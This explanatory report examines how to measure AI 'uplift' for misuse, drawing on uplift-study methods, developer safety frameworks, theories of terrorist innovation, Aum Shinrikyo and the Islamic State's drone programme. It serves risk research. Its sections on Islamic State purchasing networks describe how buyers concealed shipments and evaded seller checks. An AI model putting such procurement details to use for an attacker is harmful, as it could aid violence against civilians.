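# What Armed Groups' Use of Consumer Drones Shows About Realistic AI Uplift

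## What AI uplift means and why consumer drones are a useful test

In AI safety, "uplift" means the difference a tool makes to what an actor can do, compared with the next best means available. Researchers mostly use the word about harm, asking how much further a would-be attacker could get with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) than with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, so most answers rest on indirect evidence, and some of it comes from consumer drones. These small remotely piloted aircraft, usually quadcopters, went on open sale more than a decade ago. Anyone could buy them, including armed groups (organised non-state bodies that use violence, from insurgents to drug cartels) and lone attackers (individuals or very small cells who act without an organisation's direct support).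 There are now records of who managed to use drones, how quickly and to what effect.

### Uplift as a comparison

A model gives no uplift if the dangerous text it produces is also on the first page of a web search, or if people cannot put its answers to use, even when it can pass a difficult exam. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much current safety testing on these grounds. In red-teaming, for instance, testers try to get harmful output from a model and usually stop when they succeed. They rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could have done without the model.

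Their remedy is an experiment with three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They then divide the performance of people with AI (HAI) by the performance of people without it (H):

U = HAI / H

A ratio of 1 means no gain, and 5 means a fivefold gain. If people without the model score zero and people with it score above zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given someone a new ability. This sign can mislead in small studies. If 20 people try a task without AI and all fail, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as about 14 percent, so some people may already have the ability.

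People also change what they do once they have a new tool, which makes uplift harder to measure. For this reason METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time a person's pre-AI workload takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks the person chooses when AI is available. Uplift in value compares the value of what the person gets done with and without AI, allowing for the change in tasks. A programmer might use AI to finish in one hour chores that would have taken ten, yet gain far less than tenfold in value, because without AI they would have skipped most of those chores. Similarly, a militia that starts filming its raids from the air has taken up a new task, so the time a drone saves is a poor measure of what the footage is worth to it.

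The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies. One said that the control group always has some technology, so the result is "always relative to something". The researcher gave the example of AI coding assistants, which studies compare with editors that already completed lines of code automatically.

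The leading developers have picked different reference points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the company's models with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

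The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. If a new model is no better than an open-weight model, which anyone can already download and run without its developer's control, it may give large uplift measured against 2021 but none measured against today's next best means. Both figures are useful, because a fixed baseline tracks how much the world has changed and a moving one isolates what a single release adds. If only the moving baseline is used, a large change in absolute capability can go unnoticed because each step looks small, a danger one interviewee compared to boiling a frog. Google in effect uses both. It sets its thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when it decides on a release it also weighs what other public models already offer.

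### From a task to an outcome

Task uplift is uplift on one defined task, such as answering questions or completing a laboratory step. Outcome uplift is uplift in real results, which for misuse means successful attacks or people harmed. Suppose an apprentice baker answers 60 out of 100 questions about bread correctly with a cookbook and web search, and 90 with a chatbot. The task uplift is 1.5, the ratio of the two scores. But if the apprentice makes saleable bread on 10 of the first 30 mornings with or without the chatbot, because the hard part is handling the dough, there is no outcome uplift.

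In the bakery example, the task result overstated the outcome. A task result can also understate it. For example, a chatbot might not improve a baker's quiz score but still help save a batch by diagnosing what went wrong.

Researchers who study misuse cannot avoid this gap, because they cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack. They use safe proxy tasks instead, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a proxy does not reliably predict performance on the real task. Students or professionals also stand in for malicious actors, who do not sign up for trials and have different motives and constraints. A study must also pick one route to harm out of many, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Google's threshold for weapons of mass destruction refers to additional expected harm, which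 is close to outcome uplift, but before release a developer can measure mostly task performance.

Part of the gap between the two may come from the kind of knowledge a project needs. Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can record as text, diagrams or video, such as a recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice or a teacher and that instructions alone do not convey, such as judging by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. A language model mainly provides codified knowledge. But when a user shows it a photograph of a collapsed loaf and it suggests a cause, the exchange is closer to having a teacher than to reading a recipe. Experiments are needed to measure how much closer.

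Uplift also depends on the bottleneck, the step that most limits success, because improving other steps changes little. If the bakery's oven holds 40 loaves, a faster mixer will not let it bake more at once. The same applies to chances of success. Suppose the apprentice gets the dough right half the time and the baking right one time in fifty, and a good loaf needs both. If the two are independent, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A tool that made the dough right every time would raise this to one in fifty, and only better baking could raise it further. The uplift ratio would be 2, but 49 in 50 attempts would still fail, so the ratio means little without the starting success rate.

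Adoption capacity is the money, people and organisational flexibility that a group needs to turn a new technology into a working capability. A new kind of oven costs money, needs someone who can run it, and may require changes to the night shift. A chain of bakeries can usually manage this, but a one-person shop may have the money and not the staff. Adoption lag is the time between a technology's public availability and a group's regular, effective use of it. For the bakery, it runs from the day the oven goes on public sale until the oven produces good bread every morning. The lag does not end with the first successful loaf. This distinction matters for drones because a single dramatic flight can look like a capability.

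### What changed around 2013

Before the 2010s, an armed group that wanted an unmanned aircraft had poor options. Military models generally required a state sponsor. Hobby aeroplanes were on sale but hard to use for anything ambitious. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) describes an American plotter, later arrested by the FBI, whose aircraft needed a long runway, could carry little and did not fly steadily.

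The ready-to-fly quadcopter removed most of these obstacles. Its sensors measure the aircraft's tilt many times a second, and an onboard computer adjusts the speed of each rotor to keep it level. Satellite positioning lets it hold its place in a breeze or follow a route the user has set in advance. It rises straight up, so it needs no runway. Manufacturers had built the pilot's feel for the controls, a form of tacit knowledge, into the product, so the buyer no longer had to acquire it.

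Professional drones had offered some of this ease earlier. In 2011 Libyan rebels obtained a small commercial drone from a Canadian company. A person with a stake in the company said they needed "barely a day of training", though a seller has reason to overstate how easy its product is to use. Hobbyist drones later offered similar ease at a much lower price. In 2020, Chávez and Swed described them as unregulated, simple enough for children to fly, and priced at a few hundred dollars, while the commercial class above them cost thousands or tens of thousands. In a later chapter, *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, the two date the turning point to around 2013. Until then, drones had been largely confined to higher-capacity groups, but afterwards a broad range of militants and criminals could obtain them, including the Islamic State, whose programme became the best known.

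The consumer drone market came close to a natural experiment, a useful comparison that arises without a researcher arranging it. It made a cheap, legal and capable technology available to everybody at roughly the same time. If access were all that mattered, groups with similar aims should have adopted drones at a similar pace and with similar results. Where they did not, something other than access must explain the difference. A chatbot subscription is also cheap, legal and open to nearly everyone, so the drone record interests people who study AI, although software that gives advice differs from a flying machine in ways that limit the comparison.

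The test is imperfect because drones were not distributed at random. Groups that adopted them may have differed from the rest in their needs, enemies or terrain, and even a capable group won't fly a drone if it sees no use for one. Almost every group had access to the market, but getting a drone delivered was harder in some places, such as a besieged city.

The most likely limits on armed groups' use of drones are tacit knowledge, organisation and supply chains, and each can be tested against the record. Stabilisation took over much of the flying, but results may still have depended on practice and on having someone who could teach. If so, groups with the same hardware should have got very different results, and experienced people should have been hard to replace. If organisation was the limit, drones should have favoured groups that could pay for a workshop, assign people to it and tolerate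 failed trials, while individuals with the same machine and the same videos fell behind. If supply chains were the limit, drone activity should have risen and fallen with the flow of aircraft, batteries, spare parts and munitions to the place of use. These explanations can overlap, since a well-run organisation also finds it easier to recruit instructors and keep a purchasing network going, but they have different implications for AI. Advice from a model might substitute for some missing expertise or help someone find a supplier, but it cannot deliver a battery.

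### Why the estimates matter

Developers tie decisions about releasing models to judgements of uplift. OpenAI places a model in the second of three tiers for chemical and biological risk if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further protections. Its second tier for cyberattacks refers to "removing existing bottlenecks". Anthropic asks whether its systems could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. When a model reaches a threshold, developers take measures such as filtering its answers, tightening security around its files or, at Google, preparing a safety case, a structured argument that deployment is acceptably safe. Developers sometimes act without proof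 that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out, and reports strengthening its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached its high-capability threshold for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes major developers releasing models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, although the effect on real-world risk remained very uncertain.

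Governments need estimates for similar reasons. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, defines catastrophic risk to include the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anyone applying this definition has to judge what the model added. Underestimating it may let a dangerous product out, while overestimating it may keep useful tools from medical researchers and network defenders. Vaccaro and colleagues think underestimating is worse, and want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a fivefold uplift. Their preference is reasonable where the possible harm is catastrophic, but it doesn't settle how much ordinary benefit a society should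 give up for the extra caution.

Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use them together. Experiments can compare novices with and without AI under controlled conditions, but only on proxy tasks. The drone record covers real attackers and real outcomes but has no control group. Captured documents in that record can show what a group bought, whom it trained and where it got stuck, but only for groups whose paperwork survived. Case comparisons examine groups that had similar opportunities, and statistics test whether a pattern holds across many groups, though a correlation may have several causes. Criminal cases show how individuals planned, but they overrepresent people the police caught. Interviews and company reports cover what armed groups do with AI now, but only as far as members will talk and companies can detect it. Theory helps predict which pattern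 each suspected limit would produce. Risk models then combine all of this into an estimate of harm, and a careful model shows which assumption the estimate depends on most.

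## Theories of how armed groups take up new technology

### Why most groups keep to familiar weapons

Most armed groups are slow to take up new weapons. Dolnik (2006), in *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, reviewed some fifty years of terrorist attacks and found very few that were creative in any way. Groups relied on a few methods, such as shootings, bombings and hostage-taking. When they changed, they usually improved a familiar method or used several at once. Even the September 11, 2001 attacks fit this pattern. The attackers carried simple blades and revived hijacking, which aviation security planners had come to regard as nearly obsolete, but they seized several aircraft at once and used them as weapons. *Choose your weapon*, a study of how terrorist groups select weapons, similarly observes that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on the gun and the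 bomb. It argues that a group's goals and size explain much of its mix of weapons.

Armed groups have good reasons to be cautious about new weapons. A new weapon uses up scarce money, few members know how to handle it, and it may kill them by accident. The Irish Republican Army lost more than 120 members to bombs that went off too early, with the heaviest losses in the early 1970s, when it had little experience with explosives. A group whose existing methods work has little reason to risk such losses again.

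Dolnik defines innovation as either introducing a new method or improving an old one. By this broad definition, armed groups do innovate, but they almost always adapt something that armies or civilians already use. He still held this view in a 2016 chapter in *Terrorist Innovation*, where he called such change evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Progress in civilian technology therefore matters a great deal, because it gives groups more to adapt.

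Groups also respond differently to the same pressure. After airports installed metal detectors, none of the leading groups switched from hijacking airliners to bombing them, although many writers held that terrorists had done so and the overall totals seemed to support this. Dolnik looked at each group separately and found that the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, the most active hijacker among political groups, never turned to bombing airliners in flight, while the groups that bombed the most airliners had never hijacked any.

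To find out what sets innovative groups apart, Dolnik compared four of them on ten factors, including ideology, resources and openness to new ideas. Ambition and urgency made groups escalate, but usually by attacking more often or choosing a wider range of targets, with much the same weapons. The best predictor of innovation was a group's emotional attachment to a particular weapon or to innovation itself. The Greek group 17 November had no such fascination with new technology. It hardly changed its methods in 27 years of operation, and Dolnik concluded that this was largely its own choice. In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (2007), Jackson and Frelinger used a random sample of recorded attacks and also found significant differences between groups' technology strategies.

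Dolnik built his theory from only four cases and tested it on the same four. A fascination with technology is also easier to recognise after a group has innovated than before. Even so, his theory clearly predicts that most groups will ignore consumer drones or use them to support what they already do, while a few enthusiasts will go much further.

### How groups learn

A group that decides to change still has to learn how. Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied this in *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), using case studies and interviews with police and intelligence officials. They break organisational learning into four processes:

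- **Acquisition:** the group obtains knowledge from allies, hired experts, books or its own trials.
- **Interpretation:** it works out what the knowledge means and whether a method is worth pursuing.
- **Distribution:** it gets the knowledge to the members who need it.
- **Storage:** it keeps the knowledge in a form that survives the death or arrest of the person who learned it.

A failure in any of the four can stop a group from improving. Underground groups find it especially hard to distribute knowledge, because the meetings and messages that spread it also expose members to the police.

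The Provisional IRA's mortars show how these processes work together. The group reportedly got its codified knowledge from plans in military reference books, but it still had to learn through early failures and long practice how to build working mortars and use them well. Much of that skill stayed in the heads of individual members. Officials estimated that the group learned to use more than 30 kinds of weapon over its history. Other groups had less success with weapons they already knew. When Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant group in Southeast Asia, set 38 bombs on Christmas Eve 2000, almost half failed to explode.

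Jackson's team chose groups that had learned well, since these pose the greatest danger. Their cases therefore cannot show how often groups try to learn and fail. The team also acknowledges that little data exists on what happens inside such groups. When analysts infer learning from better results, as they often do, the theory can explain an improvement only after the fact.

The political scientist Michael Kenney's account centres on the difference between instructions and skill. In *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), which compares drug traffickers with Islamist militants, he uses the Greek terms techne, roughly codified knowledge, and metis, roughly tacit knowledge. The internet offers militants plenty of techne but very little metis, so people who learn mainly from online manuals should make basic mistakes, and groups with training camps or veterans should do better.

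In a later study for the US National Institute of Justice, Kenney concluded that jihadists' "ability to learn is limited". Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, accept that this may have been true when he wrote it but think consumer technology has since made learning more routine. They agree with him that skill is hard to pass on, because some of it is lost when experts write down what they do, and secrecy makes it hard for militants to meet and practise. Before 2001, al-Qaeda avoided much of this problem by training recruits at its camps in Afghanistan, and many of them later took their skills home.

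If Kenney is right, good drone instructors should be scarce and valuable. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) describes the Islamic State sending 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin in late 2024 to teach fighters of its West African branch to operate drones. Specialists from the Lake Chad basin later went to the Sahel. Fighters in both places could in principle have learned from videos, so the group evidently thought teachers were worth the cost and risk of moving them. This is evidence that instruction helps, though the fighters might still have learned without it, but more slowly.

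### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known evidence that money and formal education are not enough comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult and one of the four groups in Dolnik's comparison. Few armed groups have been as well placed to develop an advanced weapon. Dolnik writes that it had up to $1 billion and more than 20 university-trained scientists, and Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues cite estimates of more than $1.5 billion at its peak. It also had a secure base in Japan, where it owned property, made computers and ran a hospital.

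Aum turned to biological weapons in 1990, after a humiliating defeat in national elections. A team led by a molecular biologist chose an agent from the scientific literature, and weeks later the cult was using trucks to spray its product in Tokyo. Nobody was hurt, and nobody outside the cult noticed. Another biological attack in June 1993 also harmed no one. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and exposing nearly 3,800.

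Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and several colleagues interviewed former members of the cult for their report *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They emphasise tacit knowledge, the practical experience of a particular kind of work that a scientific degree does not provide. They also describe how the cult's strict hierarchy made the weapons programmes easy to start and pay for, but distorted their development and made honest assessment difficult. Dolnik similarly describes how the leader, Shoko Asahara, was furious when attacks failed, which gave his scientists a strong reason to promise quick results.

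In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, compares Aum with state programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq. She argues that the expertise needed to make bioweapons belongs to teams more than to individuals or documents. Specialists develop it by working together for years under managers who let them share problems. Secrecy hinders this by separating people who need to talk and cutting them off from outside colleagues. Even governments with large budgets struggled, so recruiting a few scientists does not give a group a working programme.

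In RAND's terms, Aum was strong on acquisition and weak on interpretation. The weakness was partly due to poor feedback. A novice drone pilot sees the crash, usually has some idea of the cause and can try again the same day. After a biological attack that nobody notices, a group knows only that something went wrong. This difference alone would make drones easier to master than biological weapons. It also suggests that advice could be most valuable for diagnosing failures, although researchers dispute how far AI can remove the barrier of tacit knowledge.

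Aum's failure had too many possible causes to show how much tacit knowledge mattered. The cult divided its effort among biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, lasers and a plan to manufacture 1,000 rifles. Haste and bad management could have ruined the biological programme even if every scientist had been experienced. Aum had much more success with chemistry, so the difficulty depends on the technology. Danzig and his colleagues also warn that failures may come before success, and because of the 1995 police crackdown, nobody knows what Aum would have achieved with more time. Its record shows only that wealth and scientific training can fall short.

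### Cost, organisation and open technology

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, developed a more general theory, called adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He mainly wanted to explain why some states take up major military innovations, such as aircraft carriers, and others do not. In his theory, adoption depends on the innovation's financial cost, which tends to be lower when the technology has a civilian market, and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Organisations cope better with change if they experiment, define their purpose broadly and are too young to have powerful members with an interest in the old ways.

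How expensive an innovation is and how much it disrupts existing routines together determine how it spreads. Rich organisations are the first to adopt expensive innovations that fit their routines. Flexible organisations have the advantage when an innovation is cheap but disruptive, even over much richer rivals. Innovations that are both expensive and disruptive spread slowly and to few organisations, while those that are neither can spread to almost anyone.

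Horowitz applied the theory to suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to recruit, train and think about its members differently. This helps explain why long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatists of ETA did not adopt it, while many younger groups did. He also tested statistically whether ties between groups helped the tactic spread. However, a group's age is a rough measure of how rigid its habits are, and ideology can also keep a group from adopting a tactic. Dolnik notes that Hamas saw the tactical advantage of using women in suicide attacks but refused female volunteers on religious grounds for almost ten years.

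Consumer drones are cheap, but how much organisation they require depends on how a group uses them. A group that already films its attacks can hand a drone to its cameraman. A sustained bombing campaign needs pilots, workshops, a steady supply of parts and commanders who know what to do with the aircraft. Adoption-capacity theory therefore predicts that armed groups will adopt drones quickly and widely for filming and scouting, and much more slowly for regular attacks.

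Horowitz concentrates on the adopter, while the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin pays more attention to the technology. In *Power to the People* (2020), she distinguishes closed innovation, in which states control who may develop and use a technology, as with nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which the public can buy, study and alter it. Her main historical examples of wide diffusion are dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 and sold for mining and construction, and the AK-47 rifle. The technologies that empower small groups tend to be cheap, simple, portable, easy to conceal and useful for many purposes, and are rarely the most advanced of their time.

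A quadcopter has all of these features, so Cronin's theory predicts that drones will reach small groups and individuals and that governments will struggle to prevent this. A weakness of the theory is that its examples, dynamite and the AK-47, were already known to have spread widely. Model aircraft were on open sale for decades, yet armed groups made little use of them, which suggests that ease of use matters at least as much as open availability.

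AI models fall on both sides of Cronin's distinction. When people use a chatbot through a company's website, the company can refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is more like dynamite in this respect, because its developer cannot recall it once others have downloaded it. But dynamite is destructive in itself, whereas most of a language model's output has no effect until somebody acts on it.

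### The four-stage adoption curve

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues add a timetable. They describe a typical sequence of four stages and illustrate it with social media and drones:

1. **Early adoption:** a group tries a new technology and mostly fails. In 2002 members of a network in Virginia were buying equipment for the drone programme of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. They complained to a seller that a system with a promised range of five miles lost its signal after 200 metres.
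2. **Iteration:** manufacturers improve the product for their ordinary customers, and armed groups benefit along with everyone else. For drones the authors date this stage from 2005 to 2014. Range, control, payload and price still held back less sophisticated groups.
3. **Breakthrough:** the group's success rate rises sharply. For drones this came between 2014 and 2018, soon after the Chinese company DJI launched its ready-to-fly Phantom in January 2013. Estimated worldwide sales of commercial drones grew from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015.
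4. **Competition:** companies and governments develop countermeasures, and the group tries to get round them. By 2018 at least 155 manufacturers were making counter-drone systems. The outcome of this stage is open.

In the second stage, which contains the theory's main mechanism, a company trying to please hobbyists removes the obstacles that had defeated militants, who pay nothing for the research. As the theory would predict, a purchasing network for the Islamic State mostly bought components for home-built aircraft in 2014, then shifted to complete commercial drones in 2015. The mechanism also suggests why Aum's wealth helped it so little with biological weapons, since no consumer product in that field was getting better and easier to use every year.

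The authors warn against treating early failures as proof that a threat is imaginary. They compare these failures to the unfinished products that technology companies release to learn from their customers. This advice is useful but makes the theory difficult to refute. A failed attempt may or may not lead to later success, and the authors themselves say that some groups succeed at once and others never do. Both of their case studies concern technologies that armed groups eventually used well. A stronger test would include technologies that groups tried and abandoned.

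### The 2019 forecast about AI

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues also used the curve to forecast how violent groups would use AI within five years. They rated a system as likely to be adopted if it was, or soon would be, commercially available, cheap and easy to use, and if it suited what groups were already doing. They rated most other systems as only possible. They added that rating a system as likely to be adopted did not mean they expected groups to succeed with it.

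The "likely" list had two uses. Groups would make deepfakes, such as false videos of Western soldiers desecrating the Quran, and run chatbots to post inflammatory material or approach recruits. The "possible" list had three: software that maps social networks to find recruits or targets, AI voices that deceive people over the telephone, and recognition software that tracks people or guides drones. The authors were especially doubtful about AI voices, which they thought violent groups were unlikely to manage within the period.

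The five-year forecast period ended in November 2024. The forecast was most accurate on synthetic media. Days after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of the Islamic State circulated a video with an AI-generated newsreader, and more such broadcasts followed. This use was less dramatic than predicted, since the newsreader presented the group's propaganda and did not impersonate an enemy. The chatbot forecast was at most partly right. Programs that write fluent text became far better than predicted, and militants' supporters experimented with them, but there was little public evidence of an armed group using an automated recruiter.

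The forecast was too cautious about imitation of voices. Criminals were cloning voices for fraud well before the period ended, and in early 2024 fraudsters on a video call impersonated colleagues of an employee at the engineering company Arup and obtained about $25 million. This counts against the forecast only if ordinary fraudsters belong in a report about violent groups. Public evidence for the other two "possible" uses was thin. By late 2024 Ukraine's armed forces had drones that could recognise and follow a target, but they had the support of a state and an arms industry. A forecast that something is "possible" cannot really fail when it has no probability attached.

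One of the two "likely" uses clearly arrived and the other arrived in part, which is a respectable result. The most important omission was AI as a source of expertise. None of the five listed uses involved technical advice, which is now the main concern in research on uplift. The paper described chatbots as tools for taking grocery orders or answering customers' questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of the forecast period anyone could ask a general-purpose model to explain a technical subject, translate a document or write software. The method worked for deepfakes because the apps already existed in 2019, but it could not anticipate a new kind of product.

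### Plateaus and bursts

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Don Rassler, who study terrorists' use of drones, see adoption as less gradual. They borrow the idea of punctuated equilibrium, the theory in evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Dass uses their account in his model, which separates a group's internal characteristics, such as its leadership and technical skill, from outside influences, such as the example of other groups.

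Veilleux-Lepage and Rassler divide the history of terrorist drone use into three periods. The first, from the 1990s to 2014, was a long plateau with many plots and experiments but few results outside groups with state support. The second was a burst from 2014 to 2018, when the Islamic State showed that a group could turn commercial drones into weapons and use them in large numbers. The third, from 2018 to 2024, was another plateau, when other groups copied the Islamic State's methods without changing them much. The Houthis in Yemen were the main exception, because Iranian help gave them drones with a much longer range.

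The plateau-and-burst model agrees with the adoption curve about 2014 but explains the timing differently. The curve follows one technology as its makers improve it. In the plateau-and-burst model, a shock or one group's success changes what all the other groups think is possible, and they copy it. Commercial drones kept improving after 2018, yet most groups' methods stayed much the same, which bursts explain more easily than steady progress does.

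The number of users can keep growing unnoticed after methods plateau. According to Dass, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen took up drones only in mid-2023, when its leader wanted to improve the group's image during a period of decline. By then, easy-to-fly quadcopters had been on sale for about ten years. The group's adoption lag was longer still, since adoption requires regular and effective use, not just a first use. The market had not changed suddenly in 2023, and the group obtained its drones with help from the Houthis, so its leadership and contacts probably had more to do with the delay and its end than the market did.

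Veilleux-Lepage and Rassler expect the next burst to come out of the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used enormous numbers of drones, including fast first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly through a live camera feed. Dass reported in March 2026 that several armed groups in the Sahel were using drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, a method introduced in the Ukraine war to defeat countermeasures. This copying is an early sign of the predicted burst, but it would count as one only if many groups used such drones regularly and effectively.

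If groups change their methods mainly when someone else demonstrates a success, as the model proposes, then several years without a successful use of AI are weak evidence of what will happen after the first one. However, bursts are easiest to identify afterwards, and the model gives no reliable way to tell whether a plateau will end in a burst or continue.

### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most on individuals and small cells. Cronin's suggests that they will gain a lot, because the technology is cheap and simple. Kenney's suggests that they will fall behind because they have nobody to teach them, and RAND's because they have no colleagues to share the work of learning. On timing, the adoption curve implies steady improvement, while the plateau-and-burst model implies long waits. Most of the authors wrote before capable chatbots existed, so the predictions for AI in the table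 are extrapolations from their reasoning.

| Theory | Prediction for drones | Prediction for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative choice of weapons | Most groups use drones to support familiar methods, and a few enthusiasts go much further | Most groups use AI for work they already do, such as propaganda |
| Organisational learning | Groups that review their flights and share the lessons improve, while others lose skills along with their members | AI makes knowledge easier to acquire, but groups must still judge it, share it and retain it |
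| Practised skill | Instructors and experienced pilots are scarce and hard to replace | Gains are large on written tasks and smaller on physical ones, unless a model can act as a teacher |
| Adoption capacity | Filming and scouting spread quickly, but few groups sustain bombing campaigns | Uses that require no reorganisation spread first |
| Open technology | Small groups and individuals gain, and states struggle to prevent it | Open-weight models spread beyond their developers' control |
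| Adoption curve | Early failures give way to a breakthrough as manufacturers improve their products | Clumsy early uses become effective as developers release better models |
| Plateaus and bursts | Methods change little for years, then many groups copy one group's success | Little seems to happen until one group demonstrates a use that works |

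## The Islamic State's drone programme in captured files and court records

The Islamic State is a jihadist organisation that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014 and governed them as a self-declared state until a US-led coalition and its local allies drove it out. It ran its drone programme with committees, purchase orders and forms, much as it ran its other activities. Enough of the paperwork survived to make this the best-documented case of an armed group adopting consumer drones.

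The evidence comes from three sources. Files from Mosul, the largest city the Islamic State held, describe how the group organised its drone programme. Court cases in Denmark and the United States show what its buyers ordered. Conflict Armament Research, which investigates the origins of weapons found in war zones, traced captured drones to the shops that sold them.

### Two buying networks

The trail starts in Copenhagen with Basil Hassan, an engineering graduate who had begun training as a pilot. He left Denmark in 2013, and police suspected him of trying to murder a critic of Islam. *The Controller*, written by journalists who attended the trial of his helpers and published by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, describes how he obtained parts. From that autumn he ordered model-aircraft parts online and had them delivered to friends in Denmark, who posted them on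 to Turkey or Lebanon, often packed with chocolate, children's clothes or potato chips.

In April 2014 police found a USB drive in one friend's wallet. It held a spreadsheet of purchases worth more than $120,000, kept in the name of the al-Bara' bin Malik Brigade. Several intelligence services identify this brigade as the unit that developed the group's drones. The USB drive also held drone footage of a Syrian army base. The footage matched scenes in a propaganda video about the group's August 2014 attack on the base, so someone had scouted it from the air at least three months beforehand.

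In November 2019 a Copenhagen court found three men guilty of helping a terrorist organisation by buying drones and components for it between 2013 and 2017, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The court cleared them of terror charges, and the case then went to appeal.

Another network operated from Britain. Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who ran technology companies in Wales, travelled to the group's Syrian headquarters in Raqqa in 2014 and kept buying through his firms. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, reconstructs the orders from exhibits in the US prosecution of a Maryland man who had received money from the network for an attack. Sujan used invented names such as "Peter Soren". On one day in March 2015 he placed the same order with the same company 12 times, for more than $16,000 of drone parts in total. He had them all sent to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an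 hour's drive from territory the group held. Checks stopped some orders from going through. One seller cancelled an order because the delivery address did not match the payment account, and Turkish authorities held and returned another shipment.

The evidence about Sujan's older brother is weaker than Rassler's account suggests. Rassler describes the two as running front companies together in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain, and when Spanish police arrested the brother in 2017, they alleged that his firm had been sending drones to Syria. But Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) reports no evidence that he necessarily knew how Sujan was using his payment account, and a Spanish court convicted him in 2020 for sending money to a would-be attacker in the United States.

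### Where the drones came from

Rassler combines two lists to count purchases from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Nine companies in the United States and Canada sold components to Sujan's network. Seven retailers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait sold the nine complete drones that Conflict Armament Research had traced by then. No company appears on both lists, which suggests that the Islamic State had several buying networks or changed its suppliers over time.

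The total cannot all be tied to the bombing campaign. Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, reports that Sujan's early purchases were probably meant for a project to counter the sophisticated drones the United States and others were flying over the group. Only the seven retailers definitely sold the kind of aircraft that later dropped bombs.

Conflict Armament Research eventually documented 28 captured quadcopters and published the sales history of seven. Most of the seven could not be traced far. In August 2016, for example, a distributor in Singapore sold 150 quadcopters to a company in Dubai. The company told investigators that it had sold them one at a time, for cash, through a small electronics shop, and had kept no record of the buyers. At least one of the 150 ended up in Iraq. A manufacturer or regulator would have had little chance of picking out the person who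 bought it.

Goods were easier to see near the Turkish border, where they passed through fewer hands. Several of Sujan's parcels went to a family's phone shop in Şanlıurfa, which also, unusually, placed a single order for about six tonnes of an industrial chemical. A family member told investigators that the family had never sold to the group. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that such traders had knowingly helped, but argues that police could have disrupted supplies at such shops if they had noticed the pattern in time. An Iraqi intelligence officer quoted in CFJC Today's *IS using drones, other innovating tactics with deadly effect* also believed that most drone parts came from Turkey through Syria.

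### The brigade and its forms

Vera Mironova, a researcher travelling with an Iraqi military unit, obtained 21 Islamic State documents from a building near Mosul's university, and she and two colleagues at the Combating Terrorism Center (2017) analysed them. Seventeen are equipment lists, purchase requests or receipts, two are permission documents and two are completed flight reports. All appear to date from 2015.

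The flight reports carry the heading of the al-Bara' bin Malik Brigade, which answered to a Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. The same brigade appears in the Danish spreadsheet, which police seized in 2014, almost three years before the reports came to light in Mosul. The match is good evidence that both sources are genuine and that the unit lasted. The unit also had official backing. In October 2015 a provincial governor asked the committee to give his own aviation unit whatever it needed.

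Each report was a standard four-page form. Operators chose one of six types of mission and recorded the crew, the place and the route. They then completed checklists of equipment and tools and marked the flight as a success or a failure. They could also add notes. In RAND's terms, the form was a type of storage, though nobody knows whether anyone at the committee read the notes.

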